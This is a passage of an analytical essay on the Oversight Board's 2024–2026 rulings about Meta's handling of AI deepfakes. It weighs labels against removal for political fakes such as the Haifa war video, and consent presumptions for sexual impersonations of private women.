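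The Standard's *Oversight Board blasts 'inadequate' Meta safeguards for AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that Meta welcomed the decision and promised to comply within seven days. The councillor got the removal she had asked for, but only because the invented line also attacked refugees. The Board agreed with Meta that the bullying rules, which protect public figures less than private individuals, did not require removal. Under the majority's reasoning, a deepfake of her confessing to the tax evasion alleged in the caption would probably have stayed on Facebook with a label.

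## Can labels do the work of removal?

If the councillor video had not attacked refugees, most of the Oversight Board would have left it on Facebook with a prominent label. This preference for labels comes from the necessity part of the three-part test. A misleading video does most of its harm by fooling viewers, so if a label tells them the truth in time, deleting the video restricts speech without protecting anyone further. Deletion may also increase the distrust that the Board warned about.

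Labels can replace removal only where the harm comes from deception, so they can't replace it for sexual deepfakes. A label that viewers ignore is also no alternative to removal, even if it restricts speech less. But labels don't have to prevent deception as well as removal does, because proportionality allows Meta to accept a little more deception in return for a lot more speech.

Even when it recommended labels in 2024, the Board worried that they would wear off with exposure and make unlabeled fakes look genuine.

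### Do people believe a labeled fake less?

In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments with fake confession videos, many participants relied on a video even after seeing a warning and recognizing that the video was fake. Far fewer people judged the person guilty if they never heard the incriminating words. That result roughly indicates what removal could achieve, at least for people who would otherwise have seen the video, and the warnings achieved much less. Most of the warnings also told participants outright that the video was fake, which Meta's ordinary AI Info label does not do.

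The wording of a label seems to matter. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true. Labeling a headline as false had about three times the effect.

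That last result is a problem for any label that mentions only AI. In its ruling on the fake war footage from Haifa, the Oversight Board describes a video that Israel's foreign minister shared in 2025 of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. Forensic analysis later found that the video was probably AI-generated, although the prison really had been attacked. An AI label would have been accurate, but it might have led some viewers to conclude that the attack never happened.

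Evidence also supports the Board's worry about unlabeled fakes. For *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 people a mix of true and false headlines and attached warnings to some of the false ones. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them, but headlines without a warning seemed more accurate to these participants than to people who had seen no warnings at all. A second experiment, with 1,568 people, found the same pattern in willingness to share. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, presumably because people no longer took a missing warning as approval.

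These two papers tested headlines, so the effects may differ in size for video. Still, they suggest that a platform should say what is false about a fake, and that labeling only a small share of fakes may make the unlabeled ones more convincing.

### How Meta carried out the Biden recommendations

Meta replied to the Biden ruling on April 5, 2024, agreeing on its Oversight Board case page that giving people context was "now the better way to address manipulated media". It had consulted more than 120 stakeholders in 34 countries, most of whom wanted removal only in the highest-risk cases. It had also surveyed more than 23,000 people in 13 countries, and 82 percent favored warning labels on AI content that shows people saying things they never said. The survey is good evidence that such labels are popular, but it did not test whether labels work.

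Meta planned to start applying a "Made with AI" label in May 2024 and to stop removing videos under the old policy in July. It intended the gap to give users time to learn how to disclose their use of AI. In July, Meta renamed the label "AI info", according to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô's *Facebook và Instagram hạn chế đề xuất nội dung do AI tạo*. Meta later changed where the label appears on content edited but not generated with AI.

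By 2026, Meta had three labels for manipulated media, which the Oversight Board describes in the Haifa ruling:

- **AI Info.** Meta attaches this label automatically to still images when it detects the metadata that many AI tools embed in their output. For video and audio, it normally relies on users to disclose that they used AI.
- **High Risk.** This label is for media that someone has digitally created or altered, by any method, and that creates a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply it, after someone refers the post to them.
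- **High Risk AI.** The conditions are the same, except that there must also be reliable signs that someone used AI.

Meta overstates its compliance when it says it implemented all three Biden recommendations in full. The Board had asked for a policy that ignores how a fake was made, but a video edited without AI can get only the High Risk label, and only if Meta's specialists learn of it. Until 2024, Meta would delete a convincing deepfake of a politician confessing if it found one. Under the new system, the video gets an AI Info label if the uploader discloses that it is fake, which someone trying to deceive viewers is unlikely to do.

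The Board had also asked Meta to label every identical copy of a manipulated video or recording. Its 2025 ruling on an alleged phone call about rigging elections in Iraqi Kurdistan showed that Meta was not doing this. Tech Edition's *Meta slammed by Oversight Board for 'incoherent' handling of AI-manipulated content* reports that Meta could leave some copies of the same clip unmarked, and that it had relied on outside organizations to flag the recording. Uneven labeling can mislead people if they treat a missing label as a sign of authenticity. A listener who found one copy of the call with a warning and another without might reasonably wonder whether Meta had checked the second and cleared it.

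The Board's other 2025 ruling on a political fake concerned a video from the Philippines. In March 2025, within days of Rodrigo Duterte's extradition to the International Criminal Court in the Netherlands, a user reshared footage of a protest in Serbia. According to Engadget, somebody had made it look like a pro-Duterte rally in the Netherlands by adding captions and audio, including chants of his name and *Bayan Ko*, a song Filipinos sang at 1980s protests against martial law.

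In *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants*, the Oversight Board faulted Meta for not applying a High Risk label. It also found that the video was nearly identical to content that fact-checkers had already rated. Meta had therefore missed a second opportunity to warn viewers. The Board asked Meta to explain its labels publicly. A year after the video appeared, the only detailed public description of the labels was in the Board's decisions.

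### The fake ruins of Haifa

On June 15, 2025, two days into the 12-day war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that presented itself as a news source posted a video of smoking, ruined buildings. Overlaid text read "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". The clip lasted 23 seconds, according to Meta. The page had 161,000 followers, and the person who posted the video was in the Philippines. The news agency AFP had already identified a very similar TikTok video as AI-generated.

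The post drew more than 700,000 views. Several commenters pointed out that AI had made the video, and an attentive viewer might have noticed the unrealistic white birds flying through it. Six users reported the post nine times in total, but Meta's systems never sent it to a human reviewer. An automated classifier put it in the fact-checkers' queue the day it appeared, but the fact-checkers never reviewed it. This was not unusual, because Meta flags more potential misinformation than they can review.

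Meta had activated its crisis protocol for both countries, but this did not change its automated moderation. Meta's specialists examined the video only after the Board selected the case. They found no reason to remove it, since no outside partner had warned that it might lead to physical harm. They also decided that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant or urgent.

A label can't help people who have already watched the video and moved on, so the point about time has some merit. But that is a reason to label quickly, and Meta was using its own delay as an excuse. The Oversight Board also found several versions of the video still circulating on Meta's platforms weeks later, none labeled.

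The Board overturned Meta's decision on March 10, 2026. It agreed that Meta did not have to remove the post. The video probably added to the distress of people it fooled, but the Board thought it unlikely to provoke violence by Israeli civilians or to influence how their government responded to the attacks. The Board did find a High Risk AI label necessary and proportionate, because the page was posing as a news outlet during a war, when civilians badly needed reliable information.

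Internet blackouts had made that information scarcer. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organization that works with video evidence, had told the Board that realistic AI footage now "spreads faster than it can be verified", and the Board cited this. WITNESS noted that the war began shortly after Google released its video generator Veo 3.

Some Board members did not think a label was enough. They argued that fakes can do serious damage in a war without directly causing violence, for example by making it harder to find the information people need to hold governments to account. They wanted Meta to also show such posts to fewer people, either by ranking them lower or by no longer recommending them. At the time, Meta did neither when it applied a High Risk AI label, but it did show a pop-up to users who tried to reshare the post, which might have deterred some of them.

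These members had the better argument. A label informs the people who see a post, but it doesn't stop Meta's systems from showing the post to hundreds of thousands more, some of whom will believe it anyway. Withholding recommendations does the poster very little harm, since nobody has a right to have Facebook promote their video to strangers. A false rating from a fact-checker would have pushed this video down in people's feeds, so these members were asking only for what Meta already did elsewhere.

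### What the label order could still achieve

The post was already gone when the Board ordered a label. After the Board asked about the people behind the page, Meta found that the page's administrators had misrepresented who they were and deceptively inflated engagement. Meta disabled three accounts, which also removed the page and the video. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content* reports that Meta welcomed the ruling and promised to act on identical content too, where it could. The label could therefore help only people who came across other copies.

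The Board thought that earlier enforcement of the rules on fake accounts and engagement abuse could have prevented the harm altogether. This approach is attractive for pages like this one, which had been eligible to earn money through Meta's Stars program, because Meta can act against a fraudulent news page without deciding whether its war footage is true. But it won't help when ordinary users share the video because they believe it, which is part of the reason a fake spreads.

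Most of the Board's seven recommendations were about finding and marking AI content. Several relied on Content Credentials, a technical standard for attaching a file's origin and editing history to it. The standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Meta sits on the coalition's steering committee, yet the Board cited a study in which only some of the images and videos from Meta's own AI tools carried the credentials and received proper labels. The Board asked Meta to attach credentials and invisible watermarks to everything its AI tools produce, and to show users the credentials whenever they are available.

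Meta should do this, since it controls both the tools and the platforms. But this would have done little about the Haifa video, which apparently started on TikTok. Users can strip credentials from a file, so credentials are most useful for identifying content from people who aren't trying to deceive. For content from everyone else, Meta needs detection tools that work on video and audio, which the Board also asked for.

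Meta replied on May 8, 2026. Khaled Mansour, a co-chair of the Oversight Board, went through the answers in a blog post:

- Meta declined to write a separate Community Standard for AI content.
- It said it already followed the recommendation not to rely only on outside partners for warnings about dangerous misinformation. Before events that it can predict, its experts compile a list of harmful false claims. Mansour thought this too slow for a war.
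- It reported three recommendations, on credentials, watermarks and detection, as partly implemented.
- It was still assessing two more. One was to apply the High Risk labels much more often, and the other was to publish the penalties for failing to disclose AI content.

Whether labels can replace removal depends most on Meta applying the High Risk labels more often, which it did not commit to doing. Mansour noted that a few earlier recommendations had been under assessment for more than two years. He also wrote that Meta had fully or partly implemented 75 percent of the Board's recommendations since 2021, so the company does not generally refuse them. WITNESS was more critical, saying that Meta had failed to meaningfully carry out the 2024 recommendations on sexual deepfakes.

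### Labels with consequences

In the councillor ruling of September 2026, the Board asked for much more than labels. TechCentral.ie's *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security* counts nine recommendations in that case and three in the case of the female campaigner, which the Board decided on the same day. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, counts nine across both. According to these reports, Engadget and PetaPixel's *Meta's Oversight Board Orders the Company to Remove Deepfake Videos From Facebook* (2026), the Board wanted Meta to:

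- use High Risk labels in more situations,
- show posts with these labels lower in people's feeds,
- put a warning screen over certain AI content, which users would have to click through,
- impose heavier penalties on accounts that repeatedly share deceptive AI content,
- publish more data on when it applies AI labels,
- give priority to likely AI content when users report it.

TechCentral.ie adds that Meta should widen its ban on "unwanted manipulated imagery" to cover deepfakes that invent words or actions for private individuals.

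In March, only some members wanted to combine labels with reduced reach, but by September most did. The change weakens the Board's original argument, because if a label needs a warning screen and a lower ranking to protect people, it can't replace removal by itself. The Board could still say that the three measures together are less intrusive than deletion, since anyone who wants to watch the video can find it and click through.

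Meta had 60 days, until mid-November, to respond. On December 2, 2026, it announced new rules that address some of the same issues. Users must label any realistic AI-generated image, video or audio that people could reasonably mistake for a real recording. If Meta detects such a post without a label, it stops recommending the post and tells the user why. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta Blocks Unlabelled Photorealistic AI Images From Instagram Recommendations*, the post may disappear from Instagram's Explore, Reels recommendations and suggested posts, but existing followers can still see it. Meta may also stop recommending accounts that repeatedly break the rule.

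Meta had told the Board that it already penalized repeated failures to label content, but only when someone referred them to its specialists. Engadget's *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content* therefore slightly oversimplifies in presenting the new rule as a notable shift from a system without such penalties. The new rule is clearer and should affect far more posts. It also answers the Board's old objection to unannounced demotion, because users now get a notice and can ask for a review.

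Instagram will also mark posts that come from its own camera as "captured with a camera". This may be one of the more useful changes, because in the headline experiments, marking some true items as verified stopped people from trusting everything that lacked a warning.

However, Meta will reduce a post's reach for lacking a label, whereas the Board wanted it to do so for deceptive content. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Meta as saying that users can become eligible for recommendations again if they "self-disclose that their content was created with AI". A page that posts fake war footage could therefore add the label and get its audience back. The rule also doesn't cover fakes made without AI, such as the looped Biden clip.

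### The Haifa video under each response

The table below sets out roughly what would have happened to the Haifa video under each of these measures, assuming that Meta had found it in time. It also includes Community Notes, the user-written notes that began to replace professional fact-checking on Meta's platforms in the United States in 2025. The Decoder reports that Meta neither demotes posts with notes nor withholds them from recommendations. Notes can also appear late or not at all. On X, which has a similar system, 87.7 percent of the notes proposed between January 2021 and January 2025 never got enough ratings to be published.

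| Response | What viewers would see | What reach the video would keep |
|---|---|---|
| No action, as happened in June 2025 | "Live" footage of Haifa, with doubts only in the comments | All of it |
| AI Info label | A small notice about AI | All of it |
| Community Note | A correction by other users, if enough of them rate it | All of it |
| High Risk AI label, as Meta applied it in early 2026 | A prominent label, and a pop-up before resharing | All of it, minus any shares the pop-up prevents |
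| False rating from a fact-checker | A label over the video with more information | Less, because it appears lower in feeds |
| High Risk AI label, as the Board proposed in September 2026 | A prominent label, perhaps behind a warning screen | Less, because it appears lower in feeds |
| December 2026 rule, if the page does not disclose AI use | Possibly no label | Mostly the page's own followers |
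| December 2026 rule, if the page discloses AI use | An "AI content" label | All of it |
| Removal | Nothing | None on Meta's platforms, though copies remain on TikTok and X |

The video had more than four times as many views as the page had followers. Some people will have watched it twice, and some followers never saw it, but much of the audience probably didn't follow the page. Restricting the video to followers could have prevented most of those views without deleting it. A prominent label alone would have left the audience about the same size and relied on each viewer to read it and draw the right conclusion.

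### A remedy Meta has barely used

The rulings of 2025 and 2026 can't show that labels fail, because most of the posts had none. The Philippine, Haifa and councillor videos all lacked the label the Board thought they should have had, and in the Kurdish case, Meta labeled copies inconsistently. The failure was in how Meta decided what to label, which depended on deceptive users to be honest about their posts or on specialists who seldom heard about them.

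As in the councillor case, a rule requiring removal would have worked no better than one requiring a label, because no one at Meta looked at the Haifa video in response to nine reports.

The size of the failure is also hard to know. The Board asked for figures on label use in its Biden recommendations. In March 2026, it was still asking for quarterly figures on the High Risk labels, and it told Meta not to wait until it could also count the content it had left unlabeled. Six months later, the Board asked for more data again. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether Meta is applying thousands of these labels or very few.

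Even if Meta applied labels properly, they would probably protect people less than removal does. Too many participants in the confession experiments kept believing videos they knew were fake. That shortfall is tolerable for most political fakes, because the worst ones already break other Meta rules, such as its bans on false information about how to vote and on misinformation likely to contribute to imminent violence. For the rest, labeling a post with a plain statement of what is false, and no longer recommending it, seems a reasonable substitute for removing it.

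Meta is better placed than anyone to find out whether that is true. It could show every user a warning label, randomly vary which version they see, and compare how many users share the post after seeing each version.

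## When should a fake image of a person count as made without consent?

The Oversight Board wants Meta to remove sexual deepfakes, not just label them, because the women shown never agreed to them. But nobody can tell from a picture whether the person in it agreed, so a rule based on consent has to specify what reviewers should assume when they don't know. Meta and the Board have disagreed since 2024 about what that assumption should be.

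### Three conditions, one of them a signal

Meta makes opposite assumptions about consent under two of its rules. Under the ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop", which covered both images in the Board's 2024 ruling, reviewers need no evidence about consent, because Meta presumes that people don't want their faces on nude bodies. Under the rule on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which now covers both real and fake images, reviewers leave an image up unless something indicates that the person shown did not agree to share it.

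The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a ruling of June 2026, quotes the NCII rule. An image breaks it only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is non-commercial and comes from a private setting.
- The person in it is nude or nearly nude, engaged in sexual activity or in a sexually suggestive pose.
- At least one signal indicates that the person did not consent.

Meta accepts several signals that the person did not consent. The caption, comments or page title may suggest revenge. An independent source may confirm the lack of consent, such as a police record, a media report or someone representing the survivor. The person shown, or anyone with the same name, may also report the image.

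The Board concluded that only one of these signals works for a private individual, which is reporting the image herself. The press rarely covers leaks about unknown women, the police may not act on a complaint, and a first-time victim may have no organization to represent her. The person posting the image can avoid the revenge signal by writing nothing spiteful.

Meta's nudity policy bans most fully explicit images regardless of consent. Consent matters more for less explicit images, such as a picture of a woman in lingerie. Meta told the Board that it counts lingerie as near nudity only under its rule on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), to catch intimate pictures that its other rules would miss. The NCII rule therefore has the broadest definition of an intimate image, but it also requires evidence about consent.

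### Did "and" make the rule narrower?

In its 2024 ruling, the Oversight Board quoted the first condition as "non-commercial or produced in a private setting". By 2026, the condition used "and" instead of "or", so an image had to meet both parts.

On paper, this narrows the rule. A fake of a woman in her underwear on a crowded beach could meet the old condition if it was non-commercial, but it would fail the new one because a beach is not private. A fake bedroom scene might also fail if somebody sells it.

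However, there is little sign that Meta enforces the rule more narrowly. Meta's reply to the 2026 ruling, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), refers to "non-commercial content in a private setting" in one paragraph and to imagery that is "non-commercial or in a private setting" in the next. The Board applied the stricter version, which requires both conditions, without remarking on the change, and found that the video met both. The published rule did narrow, but the one case that tested it would have had the same result under either wording.

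The private-setting condition suits fakes badly, whichever word Meta uses. It makes sense for a leaked photograph, where a private setting suggests that the woman expected nobody else to see it. In a generated image, the setting is invented, so it isn't evidence of what she expected. The Board asked Meta in 2024 to drop the condition for manipulated images, but the new wording goes in the opposite direction.

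### The presumption the Board wanted and the one it rejected

In 2024, Meta told the Oversight Board that it had to keep its two rules separate because only one requires a signal that the person didn't consent. The Board replied that this was only a choice about enforcement. In its fourth recommendation, the Board asked Meta to treat any context showing that a sexual image is AI-generated or manipulated as a signal of missing consent.

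The Board admitted that this would occasionally remove an image made with the subject's consent. It took that risk seriously because it had dealt with several wrongful removals of permitted nudity, including in a case about breast cancer symptoms. But Meta already made the same assumption whenever it enforced its ban on sexualized photoshop.

The Board also considered a much broader presumption, under which Meta would treat intimate images in general as non-consensual unless it had reason to think otherwise. The Board rejected this because Meta would remove too much permitted content, and because the automated tools Meta relies on could not apply it.

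These two positions are consistent. The broader presumption would have covered real photographs, which people often post of themselves. Someone can make a fake without the cooperation of the person it shows, so its existence is not evidence that she took part. It is therefore reasonable to be more suspicious of fakes, although people do sometimes make fakes of themselves.

Meta noted in its first reply that people may share AI imagery "as a means of empowerment, art, or entertainment". Under the Board's proposal, a woman who used AI to put herself in a glamorous lingerie shoot could have the picture removed and face the penalties Meta reserves for sexual exploitation. Meta promised only to assess whether the new signal was feasible.

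In March 2026, the Oversight Board consulted advocacy organizations, academics and other experts, who suggested that platforms presume a lack of consent because the possible harm is so severe. Some thought private individuals should get more protection because they have less access than public figures to the media and other help.

The most developed version comes from the Integrity Institute, an association of people who have worked on safety at major platforms. Its *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* proposes that when a report alleges that a post shows a real person without her consent, Meta should presume the allegation is true. The poster would then have to disprove it, for example with a record of her consent or proof that the poster is the person pictured.

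This avoids much of the difficulty with the presumption the Board rejected, because an image that nobody complains about stays up. However, it is vulnerable to malicious reporting, since a stranger who dislikes a woman's pictures of herself could force her to identify herself to Meta to keep them online. Some people who post such pictures have good reasons to stay anonymous, so Meta would need a way to discount reports from accounts that often make false ones.

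### The video of a woman Meta did not know was real

The Board considered the question again in a case about a woman who was not a public figure. In September 2025, an Instagram user posted an eight-second video in which a woman moves about and adjusts her tight dress, briefly showing her underwear. The Board lists Colombia, Mexico and Peru as the countries concerned.

Meta's automated system flagged the post the next day as potentially harmful and likely to spread, but nobody reviewed it. Two users reported it for pornography a few days later. Nobody reviewed their reports or the appeal one of them made. That user then told the Board that the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend without her consent. The friend had closed her account, but the poster kept making sexualized content with her image.

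When Meta's specialists finally examined the video, they decided it broke no rule and restricted it to adults. They did not think it was explicit enough to fall under the ban on sexualized photoshop. It counted as near nudity under the rule on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), but they saw no signal that the woman had not consented. Meta told the Board that it would have removed the video if she had reported it herself.

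Meta explained that it had no sign, such as a user report, that the woman was "a real person". The Board objected that Meta had drawn this conclusion solely from the lack of a report. Someone who has left Instagram may never see a video of herself there, and would find it hard to report one.

Meta's explanation is also hard to reconcile with its own case page. When the Board selected the case in February 2026, Meta published an entry there describing the video as "impersonating a woman". Meta may only have been repeating the Board's description, but by then it at least knew that somebody claimed the woman was real, and it left the video up for another four months.

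Meta has a better excuse for its earlier inaction. According to the Integrity Institute, users had repeatedly reported the video as a non-consensual impersonation. But the Board says they reported it as pornography, and that the friend explained the impersonation in the appeal to the Board. If so, a reviewer who saw only the original reports might not have known that the woman existed. That is a reason to change the reporting form, as the Board also recommended.

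The Oversight Board ruled on June 23, 2026, that Meta had to remove the video. The Board found that the video met all three conditions of the NCII rule, because it appeared to be non-commercial and set in private, the woman was nearly nude, and AI-generated impersonation is "non-consensual by default". In *Consent at the Centre*, WITNESS welcomed the ruling as consistent with its recommendations to the Board.

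The Board's phrase is less useful than it seems, because a video that impersonates someone is almost by definition made without that person's consent. It is harder to establish whether the video shows a real person at all. The only evidence the Board cites on this point is the friend's statement. The uploader had not disclosed any use of AI, and at the time Meta was not checking videos at scale for the data that might have revealed it.

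The Board was still right to believe the friend. Few people would invent a victim and then appeal to both Meta and the Board on her behalf, and if the story was false, the mistake only removed an eight-second video from Instagram. But the Board had months to consider one post, while Meta would have to make the same judgment about huge numbers of posts, often from a one-word report.

### A narrower signal, and Meta's answer

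After the ruling on the video, the Board asked for less than it had in 2024. Under the new recommendation, Meta would treat AI use as a signal of missing consent only where the context indicates a "sexualized impersonation of real people". Reviewers would look for that context in captions, page titles and comments. If they found none, and the poster had disclosed using AI, they could conclude that the person in the video was invented. The Board still preferred its 2024 recommendation, but Meta had not meaningfully carried that out, so the Board offered the new one as a minimum.

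The new version protects fictional characters better, but a careful abuser could keep a post up by disclosing that he used AI and leaving out the woman's name. Strangers won't know who she is, but her colleagues and relatives may recognize her at once, and their reactions could affect her most. The narrower signal would therefore depend heavily on reports from people who know her.

On September 22, 2026, Meta replied that the signal was not "operationally feasible" for its rule on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). It argued that AI imagery with near nudity "does not always equate to a lack of consent" and that the person shown might be sharing it "in an affirming manner". It thought an age limit would be more proportionate in such cases.

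This objection is fair against the 2024 recommendation, which covered all manipulated sexual images, but much weaker against the 2026 one, because a woman who posts an AI picture of herself is not impersonating anybody. Meta could reasonably worry that its reviewers would confuse such posts with impersonation, but the reviewers could often check whether the account belonged to the person in the picture.

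The Board had already explained that an age limit was not enough, because the video would still circulate among adults and the limit could not prevent harassment, damage to the woman's reputation or physical abuse. The Integrity Institute likewise argued that the harm to her continues whatever the viewer's age.

Adults who see a fake image can put the person in it in extreme danger. The Digital Rights Foundation told the Board that its helpline had handled cases of Pakistani women living in Italy and Britain who were targeted with AI-generated image abuse and later killed in honor killings. An age limit would have kept those images from teenagers but not from adult relatives.

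### Should a friend's report count?

Meta accepts reports from the police, the media and its partner organizations, but at scale it does not rely on reports from other people who say they are acting for the person shown. It can't verify that they have that person's permission, and it fears they will make false claims about pictures that adults shared willingly.

The Oversight Board recommended "connected accounts". A user could name trusted friends or relatives in her settings, and they could then report intimate images on her behalf. The Integrity Institute pointed out that Meta already has a similar feature, legacy contacts, who look after a user's account after the user dies.

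Meta is still assessing the idea and says the main difficulty is verifying at scale that the person reporting has permission. That seems an odd objection to this system, since the user would have given her permission by naming the account. Meta would still have to check that she is the woman in the picture, but it has the same problem when she reports an image herself.

A greater weakness is that connected accounts would probably not have helped in the case that prompted them. The woman had closed her Instagram account, so she had no settings in which to name anyone. Some Board members saw this gap and wanted Meta to consider reports from any user who recognizes the person shown, even if that person has no account or has not named that user.

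Those members were right, provided that such a report leads to a human review and not to automatic removal. The Integrity Institute suggested a useful precaution, which is to stop recommending and resharing a reported post until someone has looked at it. If the report turns out to be false, the poster loses some reach for a few hours.

The Board also recommended a separate reporting category for AI sexual impersonation, available worldwide, and Meta is assessing that recommendation too. Meta's specialized form for intimate images, which lists deepfakes, was open only to residents of Texas and Florida at the time of the ruling.

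### Why the Board rejected face matching

Meta supports StopNCII.org, where people can create digital fingerprints of real or AI-generated intimate images so that participating platforms can detect copies. The woman in the Instagram video could not have used it before she knew the video existed.

The Board considered a system in which people could opt in to have Meta look for their facial features in potential fakes. It dropped the idea because the system would rely mainly on facial recognition, which raises concerns about privacy, surveillance and bias and has a documented disproportionate effect on marginalized communities.

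The Integrity Institute shared these concerns but thought a trial was worthwhile. It wanted the system to be strictly voluntary, used only to prevent abuse, and open to independent audits for bias.

Making the system voluntary solves only part of the privacy problem, because Meta would have to scan the faces of many people who have not signed up to find one woman who has. Meta could reduce the intrusion by scanning only posts that its systems already flag as sexual, and by sending any match to the woman instead of deleting the post. The Board does not discuss this limited version or mention that Meta was already testing facial recognition against scams that use celebrities' faces. Without the system, private women would lack a kind of protection that famous people may get.

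### A mocking video that was not sexual

A person may never have agreed to a fake image of themselves even if it has no sexual content. The Integrity Institute gives the example of an AI picture that shows a hijab-wearing woman without her hijab. The institute treats using a person's likeness without consent as a harm in itself, and would make consent the test for images of public figures too.

That goes too far as a general rule, because it would forbid an artist's fake video of Mark Zuckerberg as well as malicious impersonations of private people. If a fake is not sexual, a platform needs a further reason to remove it, such as bullying.

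The Board considered such a case in September 2026. A young Muslim woman in Europe had given a television interview as a volunteer for a menstrual health campaign. Somebody used the footage to make an AI video in which she says she holds a new official health post, promises to show viewers how to stay in shape, exercises at a gym and gives dietary advice while eating junk food. She had not discussed diet or exercise in the interview. According to the Oversight Board, the Facebook post had more than 5,000 views, and many of the comments ridiculed her weight and hijab.

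A user reported the post for bullying, but nobody reviewed the report or the appeal. After the Board took the case, Meta found no explicit statement attacking the woman's appearance. Meta's rule against "unwanted manipulated imagery" of private adults applies only if the person shown reports the image, and the woman had not.

Requiring a report from the person shown makes more sense for non-sexual edits than for sexual images. Friends often edit each other's faces as a joke, and an outsider can't tell which jokes are welcome. Meta told the Board in the Instagram case that it requires these reports because this kind of edit is not evidently derogatory or offensive.

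Unlike a joke among friends, the campaigner's video turned a health volunteer into an object of ridicule, as anyone could see by comparing it with the original interview. TechCentral.ie reports that it belonged to a wider series of fakes mocking her, some of which drew tens of millions of views across Meta's and other platforms. She could hardly have reported every copy.

On September 17, the Board ordered Meta to remove the video for bullying and harassment. It also asked Meta to extend the rule on manipulated imagery to invented words and actions. That change alone would not have been enough in this case, because someone other than the person shown reported the video. Meta would also need to accept reports from others when the circumstances make it obvious that the person shown would object.

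The bullying rules did not protect the councillor whose case the Board decided on the same day, because she was an elected politician. The distinction is defensible, since a volunteer who gives one interview has not accepted the level of mockery that comes with public office. But it means Meta has to decide how much publicity makes someone a public figure, and a viral fake can itself make a private woman widely known.

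### What became of the four 2024 recommendations

Meta and the Board give different accounts of what the company did after the ruling on the two explicit images. The table shows both accounts as of September 2026.

| Recommendation of 2024 | Meta's account | The Board's account |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Move the ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop" to the Adult Sexual Exploitation standard | Implemented, because that standard has covered AI-generated imagery since 2025 | Reframed |
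| 2. Replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual" | Does not expect to make this change, but is considering other ways to clarify the policy | Not meaningfully implemented; repeated in 2026 |
| 3. Replace "photoshop" with a broader term | Agreed in 2024; still updating the wording two years later | Not meaningfully implemented; repeated in 2026 |
| 4. Treat AI generation or manipulation as a signal of missing consent, and drop the condition about commerce and setting | Assessed it from 2024; rejected a narrower version of the signal in 2026 as not operationally feasible | Reframed, not implemented |

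The Board has the better case on the first recommendation. In 2024, it said it would count the change as made once Meta moved the ban from the bullying rules to the other standard. But in the Instagram case, Meta was still applying the ban as a bullying rule.

The October 2025 update that Meta relies on made it public that the rule on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) covers fakes. That is useful, but Meta's internal definition of intimate imagery already included manipulated images, as the Oversight Board had reported in 2024, and reviewers still needed the same kind of evidence about consent.

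On the second recommendation, Meta reasonably argued that its photoshop ban requires no signal of missing consent, and that adding such a requirement would narrow the ban. The Board did not ask for that requirement, but a reviewer who read the word "non-consensual" might think it existed. Meta could prevent this misunderstanding by stating in the rule that it presumes such images are non-consensual.

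Meta has no comparable excuse for the third. It agreed in 2024 to replace one outdated word, and the Board was still asking it to do so in June 2026.

### Removal deadlines in law

Meta can decline the Oversight Board's recommendations, but some governments now set binding deadlines for removing non-consensual intimate imagery. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such imagery, including deepfakes, or to threaten to publish it. Platforms must remove it within 48 hours of being notified. According to the Oversight Board, Britain also has a 48-hour limit, and India allows 24 hours after a complaint.

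In 2024 Meta's systems could close most kinds of report if nobody reviewed them within 48 hours. The American law gives a platform the same 48 hours to take the image down.

These deadlines make the choice of presumption more important. A platform with a day or two to act will often have to decide before it can establish whether the woman agreed. Keeping images up when in doubt risks breaking the law, while removing them will sometimes delete a picture she posted herself.

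Protection also varies by country. The Board notes that Mexico has passed legislation on digital violence, and that Peru and Colombia treat using deepfakes in a crime as an aggravating factor. It mentions no removal deadline in any of these countries, although they are the ones it lists for the Instagram video.

### What data would settle the dispute?

Meta says a new signal could remove too many consensual images, while the Board expected such mistakes only occasionally. Neither has published a figure.

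The Board could be right even if a substantial share of the images were made with consent. Suppose that leaving up a non-consensual sexual image does nine times as much harm as removing a consensual one. Removing a group of images is then the better policy if more than 10 percent of them are non-consensual. People will disagree about the ratio, but they can't apply the calculation without knowing what percentage of the images are non-consensual.

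Meta already has some of the evidence, because it has presumed for years that the images it removes as sexualized photoshop are unwanted. It could publish how many of those removals people appeal and how many it reverses because the person shown had consented to the image. It should count mistakes about satire separately, since they don't concern consent. These figures would still miss wrongful removals that nobody appealed and those where Meta closed the appeal without reading it.

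Meta could run a better test without removing any extra posts. For a few months, reviewers could keep applying the existing rule while recording which posts they would have taken down under the Board's 2024 and 2026 signals. Meta could then randomly sample those posts and try to find out whether each showed a real person and whether she had agreed, starting with the posters who could confirm that the picture was of themselves. It could check reports from friends in the same way, by asking the women pictured whether they wanted the image removed.

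Meta's objection would be weak if nearly all the extra posts showed women who had not consented. But if many came from women sharing edited pictures of themselves, the Integrity Institute's approach would look better than the Board's, because it leaves an image alone until somebody complains.

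## Is Article 19 the right standard for a company's rules?

The Oversight Board judges Meta's rules, including those on labels and consent, by Article 19 of a treaty that only states can join. Douek (2021), who shares the aims of this approach, gives one of the most thorough critiques of it in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*. Douek worries less that human rights law will constrain platforms than that it will fail to. A company could then gain legitimacy from a standard that leaves it free to do much as it likes.

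### The case for holding Meta to it

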